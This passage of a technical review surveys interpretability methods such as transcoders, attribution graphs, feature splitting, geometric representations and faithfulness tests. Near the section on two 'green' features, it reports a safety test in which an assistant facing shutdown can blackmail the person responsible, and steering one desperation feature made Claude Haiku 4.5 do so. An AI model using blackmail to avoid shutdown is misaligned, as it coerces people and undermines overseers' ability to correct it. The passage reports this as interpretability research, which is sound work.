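| TopK over all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

JumpReLU has the highest error but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its higher L0, since more active features provide more readable paths. Their own method, in the last row, has almost the same error as using a fixed number of active features in every layer, but its replacement score is 0.04 higher. It achieves this by using more features in the difficult middle layers and fewer in the last ones, while keeping the total the same. Where the errors occur may therefore matter more than their average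 size.

JumpReLU left 41% of features dead here and missed its target L0 of 360. That doesn't establish that it is a poor choice in general, because it gave the best CLTs on GPT-2 in the August 2025 tests. The difference may come from tuning as much as from the method itself.

The percentages can also make errors sound smaller than they are, because they are based on squared distances. An error of 27% means the missing part is typically about half as long as the variation the dictionary should reproduce (√0.27 ≈ 0.52).

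Matching the model's predictions is not a reliable guide either. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the MLPs' most active neurons and trained a linear correction for the output. On Gemma 3 4B, this matched the original model's predictions more closely than transcoders did, although its reconstruction error was much higher. Adding more terms to the correction reduced the reconstruction error without improving the predictions. Some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on what the model does.

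The replacement score is closer to what researchers need, but it doesn't measure whether they can understand the nodes between the prompt and the output. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that a graph of all the original neurons would have a perfect score of 1.0, because it leaves no error, but would be far too large and hard to read. Comparing replacement scores is therefore useful only if the dictionaries have similar L0 and similarly readable features. Even then, a higher score can come from shorter paths that the original model doesn't take.

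The completeness score helps locate gaps between neighbouring nodes, but it can hide how much is lost along a whole path. Its scores for the four Qwen3-8B-Base dictionaries differ by only 0.013, and those for the two tested on the "telephone" prompt by 0.02.

Scores from different studies are not directly comparable because the studies used different models and prompts, and a deeper model has more layers in which errors can enter. The dictionaries that Draye and colleagues trained have replacement scores of about 0.8 with errors of 20–30%. The best dictionary for Qwen3-8B-Base reaches 0.617 with a similar error, while the 18-layer model's CLT reached 0.61 on the "telephone" prompt with an average error of 11.5%.

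An average score also doesn't show whether a dictionary works on an unusual prompt. Zhuo and colleagues, for example, tested 100 prompts from the same mix of text they used for training, and kept only those the model completed correctly. A dictionary could do well on such a test and still fail on scrambled text, so researchers need to check the scores of the particular graph they want to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues used the scores of individual graphs to flag prompts on which their method performed poorly.

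The position of the error nodes also matters, because they were on the scrambled words that Haiku had to decipher. If most of them had been on routine words, the graph of the refused request might still have shown how Haiku recognized the harm.

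## The word "during" and the length of a line, where features divide concepts badly

A dictionary can reconstruct a model's activity well and still divide it into units that don't match the steps a researcher wants to explain. Ameisen and colleagues found an example when they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". A general "say during" feature would have been active on all twelve, but no feature was. Each feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, perhaps because it represents a particular kind of context in which "during" comes next.

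The features also became less general as the CLT grew. Larger dictionaries tend to leave smaller errors, so researchers have to choose between features that are too narrow and a graph that misses more of the computation.

### Splitting and absorption

The "during" features are an example of feature splitting, in which several specific features take the place of a general one. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with punctuation. A small dictionary may have one feature for all punctuation marks, while a larger one has separate features for commas, periods and question marks. Each specific feature is easy to label, but the larger dictionary has no feature for punctuation in general, a concept the model may use.

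In feature absorption, a general feature remains but is no longer active on some examples of its concept. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. A dictionary with 300 features had one for female words, which was active on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In a dictionary with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature was no longer active on "Lily", because a new feature represented that name instead.

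Both effects come from the pressure to use few features. Suppose a model represents "Lily" as the sum of two directions, one for female names and one for this specific name. A dictionary can describe the sum with two active features, or with a single "Lily" feature whose decoder vector contains both directions. The reconstruction is the same, but training favours the single feature because fewer features are active.

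This can mislead someone reading a graph. If the model uses the direction for female names to predict "she", the graph for a sentence about Mary has an edge to "she" from the general feature, while the graph for a sentence about Lily has one from the "Lily" feature, so one mechanism looks like two. Even an intervention could seem to confirm that there are two mechanisms, because suppressing the general feature would affect the prediction for Mary but not for Lily.

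Ameisen and colleagues work around the problem by grouping related features into supernodes by hand. This takes a lot of work and probably loses information. It also makes it hard to test whether a mechanism is general, because a different subset of the relevant features may be active on each prompt.

### How Haiku keeps track of its position in a line

Some concepts are hard to divide into features because they vary continuously. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied one such concept, the length of a line, in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and source code. To predict a line break, Haiku needs the number of characters in the current line, the line width and the length of the next word, but it receives only tokens, which don't come with character counts. In the main example, Haiku correctly predicts a newline when the line width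 is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and period.

The attribution graph divides the newline prediction into sensible steps. Features for the current position and for the width of the previous line activate features for an approaching line end. The line-end features and a "say aluminum" feature together activate a feature that promotes a newline.

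Gurnee and colleagues then looked for all the features that track position. They rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, so they knew the character count at every token. Ten features responded to the count, each over a limited range. One was active at roughly 35–55 characters and another at 45–65, and the ranges became wider further along the line. At most counts, two features were active, and their relative strength gave a more precise position than either alone.

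This overlap suggested that the features each covered part of a continuous curve. To look for the curve, the researchers averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. Such a curve is a simple example of a manifold, a shape on which one can move smoothly from point to point. Reconstructing the averages from the ten features alone gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the feature directions.

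The curve is a compromise between two simpler ways of storing a count. If each count had its own dimension, the model would need 150 of them. If all the counts lay along one line, neighbouring counts would have to be far enough apart to stand out from noise, so the vector for 150 would be very long. A curve that winds through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinct while all the vectors stay similar in length.

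Interventions show that Haiku uses this part of the residual stream. Removing the six dimensions at an early layer greatly increased the prediction error for newlines but had little effect on other tokens. In the "aluminum" example, replacing the position on the curve with the average for another count changed whether Haiku predicted a newline.

### Comparing the count with the line width

The width of a line is stored at its newline token, on a similar curve. Attention heads compare the two, and a simplified version with circles shows how. Suppose each character corresponds to an angle of 2 degrees, so that a count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. If a head rotates the count forward by 10 degrees before comparing them, its attention score is

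score = cos(2° × (width − count − 5))

The score is highest when exactly five characters remain. This happens at a count of 45 for a width of 50 and at a count of 75 for a width of 80, so one rotation works for both. In the real model, Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose QK circuits rotate one curve relative to the other in this way. These heads attend to the previous newline when the line is nearly full.

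The QK circuit could not make this comparison if each quantity were represented by a single number. It would in effect multiply the count by the width, giving 42 × 50 = 2,100 for a nearly full line and 42 × 80 = 3,360 for a line with plenty of room. No threshold on the product could detect the end of a line at every width.

The features can describe the same step, but less simply than the rotation does. If ten features covered the count and another ten covered the width, a list of their interactions would have 100 entries. The rotation explains why the entries form a regular pattern, and it also applies to untested widths.

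The geometric description explains some connections that a researcher looking only at virtual weights could dismiss as interference between unrelated features. Because the curve lies in few dimensions, it has to bend back near itself, so features for distant counts overlap slightly.

Geometry also explains why Haiku needs several of these heads. One head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17 because it gives similar outputs for both. Other heads respond most at different distances from the line end, and the sum of all their outputs distinguishes all the relevant distances. Five heads in the first layer also combine to estimate the character count. They use the number of tokens since the last newline, at about four characters per token, with a correction for long and short tokens. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are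 added together.

The last step compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. Haiku represents the two in nearly perpendicular directions, so a plane can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues fitted such a plane to averages and tested it on real text. About 91% of the time, it ranked a position that needed a newline above one that didn't.

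They also used their explanation to find an input that disrupts the count. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous newline also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in a common format for code changes. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt drew these heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted Haiku's prediction, which supports the explanation. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and those that disrupted the prediction substantially were mainly related to code.

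The study doesn't explain how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines. It also depended on a quantity that researchers could measure and vary, which would be much harder for a concept such as harmfulness. The team still needed the dictionary of features alongside the geometric analysis. They had first tried to find the mechanism without features and made little progress, partly because they didn't know which quantities the model represented or at which tokens.

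T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports similar SAE features in open models. Their activation rises and falls with position in the line, but automatic labels often miss their role in counting. A model's size alone did not determine how well it predicted line breaks.

### Numbers on a helix

A similar structure may lie behind addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three open models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found that a number a is well described by nine values, the number itself and a pair for each of four periods T:

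a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair places the number on a circle. With T = 10, numbers with the same last digit share a position, and with T = 2, all even numbers do. A circle combined with a straight line gives a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, and the researchers also call their version with four circles a helix.

Adding two numbers then amounts to adding angles. Take 36 + 59 on the circle with T = 10, where each unit is 36 degrees. The last digit of the first number, 6, is at 216 degrees, and the last digit of the second, 9, is at 324 degrees. They add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5. This gives the last digit of 95 without a table of digit pairs. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that attention heads in GPT-J copy both helices to the last token, where MLPs in layers 14–18 build the helix for the sum and later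 layers turn it into an answer.

To test the helix representation, researchers changed the first number in a sum and then inserted a reconstruction of the original number's activation. In GPT-J, inserting the real activation raised the logit of the original answer by up to 8.34. The helix reconstruction raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical summary and 3.09 for a polynomial. So the helix's nine values contain most of what GPT-J uses for addition. On some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the statistical summary, which suggests that GPT-J's representation of numbers has further structure.

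The evidence for the addition procedure itself is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLPs combine two helices into one. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama than in the other two models.

### Whether both descriptions can be true

In the joint report from five organisations, Lindsey and colleagues said that transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures. Training rewards a dictionary for preserving information but not shape. For addition, attribution graphs show lookup-table features for particular pairs of inputs, but no helix.

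Gurnee and colleagues reply that features and curves can be two descriptions of the same thing. For this to hold, the features together must reproduce the curve, and their interactions must reproduce what the model does with it. The line-break study gives good evidence for the first condition, since ten features reconstruct nearly the whole curve. The second condition holds for the attention heads, because their weights can be expanded into interactions between features. But the feature description is needlessly complicated, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax".

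Addition is a harder case. The lookup features were found in Haiku and the helix in three other models, so neither result can be used to check the other. As shown earlier, a dictionary with additive inputs needs a lookup step whether or not the original model has one, so finding lookup features is weak evidence against a rotation. To show that both descriptions are true, researchers would have to find the lookup features and the helix in the same model, then show that the lookup features together respond to changes in the helix as the original MLPs do.

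A broader test suggests that the line-break features may be unusually tidy. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked at how SAEs represent continuous concepts such as years, colours and temperatures in Llama-3.1-8B. They distinguish three possibilities:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of features describes the whole curve.
- **Shattering:** each feature covers a separate piece of it.
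- **Dilution:** many redundant features overlap, and no small group is enough.

They trained five kinds of SAE and analysed only those that reconstructed more than 85% of the variance. On average, reconstructing a curve took many more features than the curve had dimensions, which they classify as dilution. When representing years, most SAEs had some features for the last digit, active once every ten years, and others for the decade. The curve was still present in the features' combined activity, but nobody could have recognized it from a single feature. The test covered only SAEs on the residual stream, so the result may not apply exactly to transcoders.

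The reply therefore holds in a limited sense. Features can preserve the information in a curve and sometimes divide the curve neatly, but a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a neat division.

### Dictionaries with several levels

Some proposed repairs let general and specific features exist side by side. Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, trains several dictionaries inside one another. For Gemma 2 2B they used 65,536 features, and the main part of the training loss was

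‖x − x̂(2,048)‖² + ‖x − x̂(6,144)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(65,536)‖²

Here x is the activation and x̂(m) is its reconstruction from only the first m features. If the "Lily" feature comes after the first 2,048 features, those features have to reconstruct "Lily" without it. The general feature for female words must therefore stay active on "Lily", so it can't develop a hole there.

The standard test for absorption asks whether a dictionary has features for the first letter of a word, and how often they fail on words that have their own feature. With an average of 40 active features per token, the results were:

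| Measure | Standard SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance reconstructed | 72% | 70% |

This is a large improvement for a small loss of accuracy, although training took about 50% longer.

A Matryoshka SAE doesn't record which specific feature belongs to which general one. The usual way to find such pairs is to look for features that are active only when another feature is active, but Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) show in *Tree SAE* that this can produce false matches. For example, a feature for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", appeared to have a more specific version that was active on "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time feature was also weakly active on those unrelated words.

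The Tree SAE assigns each specific feature to a parent during training and lets it be active only when the parent is. It also trains each level to improve on the reconstruction from the levels before it, which pushes parent and child towards a shared meaning. On GPT-2 small, it avoided feature splitting and absorption about as well as a Matryoshka SAE, while reconstructing activations more accurately and finding more genuine parent-child pairs. However, many of its features were dead, and some pairs still weren't related in meaning.

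Another hierarchical design, the matching pursuit SAE, had the best reconstruction in the same comparison but showed more splitting and absorption than a standard SAE. These experiments evaluated SAEs at single layers and traced no circuits, so they don't show that any of these designs would improve an attribution graph.

### Keeping geometry together

Arranging features in a hierarchy, as Matryoshka SAEs do, doesn't solve the problem of curves. Matryoshka SAEs were among the five kinds that Bhalla and colleagues tested. The researchers also tried grouping features after training, using a statistical model of which features tend to be active together and which exclude one another. The groups recovered known structures for temperature, colours and political bias, and revealed a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

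Grouping features by the similarity of their decoder vectors did not produce the right groups. Features that cover different parts of the same curve can point in quite different directions, which may be one reason Ameisen and colleagues could not build all their supernodes by clustering decoder vectors. Grouping features by activity is also unreliable, because many features respond to several concepts. Bhalla and colleagues describe grouping by activity as a workaround until someone develops dictionaries whose basic units are geometric objects.

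Work on such dictionaries has begun with images. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a design that uses blocks of features to capture curved visual concepts. For circuit tracing, a dictionary would also have to describe how the model transforms one curve into another, which attention heads do in the line-break study.

### Training the same dictionary twice

If features were the model's natural units, two SAEs trained on the same data should learn the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by varying only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder vectors were similar. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. Smaller SAEs for Pythia-160M shared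 42%, and even across nine training runs, about 35% of the features appeared in only one run.

Some of the features that appeared only once were easy to interpret, so a readable label is not evidence that a feature would appear again. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. An older type of SAE, with a different sparsity penalty, was more stable.

Transcoders have the same problem. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained them at several sizes and counted the features that had a close match in a second run:

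| Features in the transcoder | Found in both runs | Found in both runs and similar to one neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

A transcoder about 30 times as large had only slightly more than twice as many recurring features. In the smallest transcoder, more than three quarters of the recurring features each closely matched a single neuron of the original MLP, which suggests that these features recur because of the neurons.

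Stability also depends on the number of active features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that about 64% of features were stable with 64 active per token, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. Six statistics from a single training run predicted fairly well which features would recur, so researchers may be able to flag doubtful features without doing a second run.

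Changes to training only partly make SAEs more consistent between runs. *Aligned Training* (2026) presents a method that makes separately trained SAEs more alike, but attributes the apparent stability of another design to giving both runs the same starting weights. A hierarchy doesn't guarantee stability either, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

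Unstable features can still be meaningful. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that each one contributes little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions, and that stable features carry most of the useful signal. But groups of unstable features often cover the same few dimensions in every run, and each run divides those dimensions differently. Bhalla and colleagues expect this for curves, which a dictionary can cut into pieces in many equally good ways.

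The line-break features are more consistent than this suggests. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into similar ranges, perhaps because the start of the line gives them all a fixed starting point. Some features still split by line width.

So retraining the dictionary would probably replace many of the individual nodes in a typical graph. A group of features that covers the same dimensions in both training runs is a safer unit of explanation. Researchers could test such a group by tracing the prompt again with the second dictionary and repeating the intervention on all of it.

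## Whether the traced steps are the model's own, tested on capitals and years

A dictionary can have small errors and sensible features but still lack mechanistic faithfulness, because training doesn't require it to follow the model's own steps. Ameisen and colleagues try to prevent this by training on varied text and by making the dictionary match the MLPs at every layer, not only at the output. They say neither measure guarantees faithfulness, so they still have to check it with interventions.

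### Seven Copenhagen features or one

The analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" shows how a simpler graph can be less faithful. The CLT shortened the path by replacing the per-layer transcoders' chain of seven Copenhagen features with features in layer 1.

The shorter version, in which one feature writes to many layers, is accurate if the seven features only amplify the same information.

Besides amplification, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features in successive layers strengthen one another. The CLT graph can't show this, because the layer-1 features determine what they will write to later layers before any Denmark feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that if the original model also relies on this mutual strengthening, the CLT is unfaithful here.

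The two graphs predict different results if a researcher suppresses the Denmark feature in a middle layer. The later Copenhagen features should weaken according to the per-layer graph, but according to the CLT graph, the layer-1 Copenhagen features should still write the same amounts to later layers. In August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues still listed it as an open question what cross-layer connections correspond to in the original model.

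According to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, common sparsity penalties can push CLTs towards such shortcuts. The penalty described earlier depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors when they are joined into a single vector. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined length is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. If four separate features each write a vector of length 1 to one layer, their lengths add up to 4. With equal activations, the single feature's penalty is half the four features' total where the tanh function is nearly straight, and a quarter of it where the function has levelled off. Training therefore favours the single feature even if the original model computes something new at each layer.

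The paper demonstrates this on a small network with hand-set weights, so the researchers knew its steps. The first layer checks whether inputs a and b differ and whether c and d differ, and the second layer checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reproduced every output without using any features in the second layer. The CLT's first-layer features worked like a table of input combinations and skipped the intermediate step. Per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer's output, recovered both steps.

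The evidence from real language models is preliminary. Gemma 2 2B, for example, has memorized the MIT software licence and continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". A per-layer graph of this prediction included features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were also active in unrelated text, and suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead. The CLT graph had no such features and looked like pure memorization. The intervention supports the per-layer graph's inclusion of the verb features, but nobody knows Gemma's full mechanism, so that graph could be wrong about other steps.

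One proposed remedy is to add up the decoder lengths layer by layer, which would raise the penalty on the single feature above from 2 to 4. Another is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In the meantime, researchers can trace a prompt with both kinds of dictionary and run further experiments where the two disagree.

### Comparing years in GPT-2

Researchers can also test the method on a behaviour they already understand. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. They found that attention heads bring information from other positions to the end of the prompt, and that MLPs 8–11 contribute most to the answer. Neurons in these MLPs suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it. When they replaced the activations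 on every connection outside this circuit, the model performed as well as before.

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025), researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features on GPT-2 small. They traced one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely outputs. They then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years and calculated how strongly each feature promoted each possible answer.

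The graph recovered the expected route from the starting year to the final position, and many of its most influential features responded to larger numbers in ordinary text. Their effects on this task were more varied:

| Starting years on which the feature acts | Answers it promotes |
|---|---|
| Nearly all, with little difference between them | Mainly above 60 |
| 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 11 only | Around 11 |
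| Below 27 | Also below about 27 |
| Odd years | Even years |

The boundary between the answers that the neurons from 2023 suppress and those they promote moves with the starting year. The first feature in the table barely adjusts to the starting year and can promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. Yet in ordinary text, the same feature is active on the later years in a passage, including one in Roman numerals. Goodfire's researchers could not explain the mismatch, but they suggest that measuring each feature in isolation may miss how the features work together.

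The fourth feature works against the correct answer for many starting years. The last feature seems to represent opposites in general, since it is also active on the "and" in "pros and cons". It had the sixth-strongest effect on the answer "20", although the 2023 study found nothing like it.

Goodfire's researchers concluded that a CLT can find relevant, interpretable features without the laborious experiments of the original study. They also found its account less clean, and some features looked like lookups for special cases. They had selected every feature from one prompt about 1711, which may explain why several act only near 11. They suggested that combining many prompts might give a circuit closer to the known one.

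*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) distinguishes two ways a dictionary can fail. It can fail on simplicity, by describing the right mechanism in a needlessly complicated way, or on faithfulness, by describing a different mechanism. The narrow features could together amount to a general comparison of years, with one group for starting years near 11, another for those near 40 and so on, in which case the dictionary would fail only on simplicity. To find out, researchers could add up the effects of all the features for each starting year, check whether the boundary moves as it should, and then change the features inside GPT-2. The replication leaves the question open because it measured the features' direct effects on the output one by one.

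### A transcoder that memorizes an example

Olah also built a case in which the dictionary is certainly wrong. The original model takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each. It does this exactly with two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. When Olah trained a transcoder on random lists of mostly zeros, it learned almost exactly these two features for each number.

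Olah then changed the training data so that one list, with a 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, made up 5% of the examples. The transcoder developed a feature for the whole list, although the original model treats this list like any other. The sparsity penalty favors this memorized solution because it needs only one active feature on the repeated list, while the ordinary solution needs three. Olah found that memorization happens only with both repeated data and pressure for sparsity, and that more of either makes it more likely.

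A simplified version of the memorized feature adds the following amount to each of the first three outputs:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

On the repeated list, the memorized feature's value is 3 − 2 = 1, so the outputs are correctly 1, 1 and 1. If the third input falls to 0.5, the original model outputs 1, 1 and 0.5, but the memorized feature alone gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. A graph of the repeated list would show each output depending on all three inputs, although in the original model it depends on only one.

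The argument for trusting transcoders is that they must match the original model after every layer, which limits how much their computation can differ from the model's. Olah compares this to requiring a sorting program to match another program's memory after every step, which would probably force it to sort in the same way. Even so, a transcoder can learn a wrong rule within a single layer, as his example shows. A CLT is less constrained, since its early features can prepare the outputs of later layers in advance.

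Olah's proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to match the original's responses to small changes as well as its outputs. The Jacobian, J, is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers in the repeated list, the two Jacobians are:

| | Effect of x₁ | Effect of x₂ | Effect of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output, original | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First output, memorized feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |

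The second and third outputs follow the same pattern. Calculating both tables in full would take too much compute for a large model, so Olah compares their effects on random vectors v and adds the average difference to the training loss:

E‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

This removed the memorized feature, though the features for the three individual numbers remained slightly distorted. Olah warns that a transcoder could match the Jacobian spuriously by adding features that are barely active but have large weights, since these change the Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. A perfect match may not be desirable in a real model. If one feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian includes traces of those other features, which the dictionary should leave out.

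He presents this as a preliminary note. Researchers don't know how often the problem occurs in language models, but the models' training text contains many repeated passages. A feature for such a passage would be correct if the model had also memorized the passage, so researchers can't tell from the feature alone whether the dictionary is at fault.

### How well graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues compared their graphs with the original 18-layer model on 20 prompts. They switched off the features in each graph one at a time and measured how much the activations of later features changed. The size of the change had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph, on a scale where 1 means two rankings have the same order and 0 means they are unrelated. Influence also predicted a feature's effect on the output better than its direct edges or its activation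 did.

A graph is therefore a good guide to which features are worth testing. But a ranking doesn't show whether the graph predicts effect sizes correctly, and this comparison also ignored whether each effect was positive or negative.

In a stricter test, the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared how the internal activity of each responded. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 means that they differ in direction by about 37 degrees. If both have length 1, the squared error is

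1² + 1² − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4

so the two figures fit together. The difference between the predicted and actual responses is then about 63% as long as the actual response (√0.4 ≈ 0.63).

The errors grow over later layers. The predicted direction gets worse gradually, while the predicted size can become completely wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that freezing normalization causes much of the error in size, because the original model rescales its activity after a change and the local replacement model doesn't. They kept attention patterns fixed in both models, so these figures don't include errors from freezing attention.

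Larger dictionaries, which reconstruct the MLP outputs better, did slightly worse on direction and considerably worse on size. Per-layer transcoders had a smaller error than CLTs one layer after the change, but the error of the largest per-layer transcoders grew slightly faster over several layers. So this test doesn't show which kind of dictionary is more faithful.

### Why steering a whole group proves little

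Many interventions worked as predicted despite these errors, probably in part because they left much of what the graph predicts untested. The researchers usually changed a whole supernode and checked whether other supernodes and the output moved in the expected direction.

The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One path in its graph starts from the words "plays" and "sport", and another from Jordan's name. Suppressing the features for either path strongly affected the answer but had less effect on the other path's features. This is good evidence for two roughly parallel paths, but not for the connections of any individual feature. Suppose two features in a group have edges of 4 and 1 to the output in the graph, but their true effects are 1 and 4. Suppressing both would still reduce the output's input by 5, as the graph predicts.

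The researchers usually reported the layer range with the largest effect, which weakens the test further. If each of 17 ranges had an independent 10% chance of producing a convincing effect for the wrong reason, at least one would do so 83% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁷). The true risk is lower because neighbouring ranges give similar results.

The acronym experiments showed that the first effect along an edge is almost guaranteed when attention is frozen. For a convincing test, researchers would specify one feature, one layer and the expected size of a distant effect before the experiment. Ameisen and colleagues say they should ideally be able to predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature. They suggest training dictionaries directly for faithfulness or looking for designs that are inherently more faithful.

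### Two features for green

Predictions about single features are difficult partly because features with similar labels can play different roles. Goel, Kauvar and Turner, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), examined two CLT features that are active when a model reads the question "What is the color of grass?" Both respond to the word "green" in similar texts and promote similar output tokens. But suppressing one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other changes nothing.

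The two features have different effects because they connect to different features later in the model. Goel, Kauvar and Turner ranked these connections by TWERA, the virtual weight corrected for how often two features are active together. The feature that changes the answer connects to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green", while the other connects to features for writing colours as numerical codes. The researchers therefore predicted that the second feature would matter for the question "What is the hex value of green?", and suppressing it changed the answer from 00FF00, the code for green, to 0000FF, the code for blue.

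To see whether this works more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with only one in each group that changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means that it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5:

| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts on which it is most active | 0.457 |
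| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Predictions based on the usual descriptions were barely better than guessing. Adding later connections improved the predictions, but they were still poor. The sample of ten groups is small, and Anthropic describes the work as preliminary.

The same approach helped in a safety test in which an assistant about to be shut down can blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognizes the scenario as a test and refuses. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than describing it. Strengthening that feature made the model blackmail the person, while strengthening the others did not. An investigator who relied on the features' labels could easily have monitored the wrong one.

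### Scores that depend on how a component is removed

As noted earlier, the result of an intervention depends on the value that replaces a component's output. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined this and similar choices for circuits made of attention heads and MLPs. Researchers commonly test such a circuit by removing everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. For the Mary and John sentences, the score is

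(logit of the right name − logit of the wrong name, circuit only) ÷ (the same difference, full model) × 100

Researchers can remove a component in many ways. They can replace its entire output or only what it sends to one other component, and they can do this at every token or only at some. The replacement can be zero, an average or a value from another prompt. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, including the greater-than study, and found that no two had used the same combination of these choices. Circuits' scores were highly sensitive to the choices, so the scores reflect the test as well as the circuit.

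Different replacement values test different claims. Setting a component's output to zero removes everything it contributes. Replacing the output with an average, or with its value on a similar prompt, removes only what varies between prompts and keeps what they share, such as general grammar. Miller and colleagues ask researchers to state precisely what they claim about a circuit, rather than recommend one correct method, and they released a library that makes it easier to compare several methods.

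In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on questions about capitals that required choosing between two cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons also reduced this preference on reworded and new questions, which would normally be strong evidence that these neurons help the model recall capitals.

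But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with values from questions about other capitals, the model's preference barely changed. The neurons have nearly the same activations on every question, so they can't carry much information about a particular country. The model needs the constant signal they provide, and setting them to zero removes it. Swapping in values from other questions revealed this, which a comparison with random neurons could not do. The same check would be useful for dictionary features, especially since multiplying activations by −1, as some experiments do, changes them even more than setting them to zero.

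### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Even a carefully tested circuit may not be the only one that fits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates this with a model whose single input, X, is either 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. A circuit with only A always gives the right output, and so does one with only B. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help choose between them, because they are the same size.

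Intervening on single components does distinguish the circuits. When X is 1, setting A to 0 leaves the original model's output at 1 because of B, but the circuit with only A outputs 0. When X is 0, setting A to 1 makes the original model output 1, but the circuit with only B outputs 0. Only the circuit with both components matches the original model every time. Switching off one component can also be misleading, because switching off A when X is 1 doesn't change the model's output even though the model uses A.

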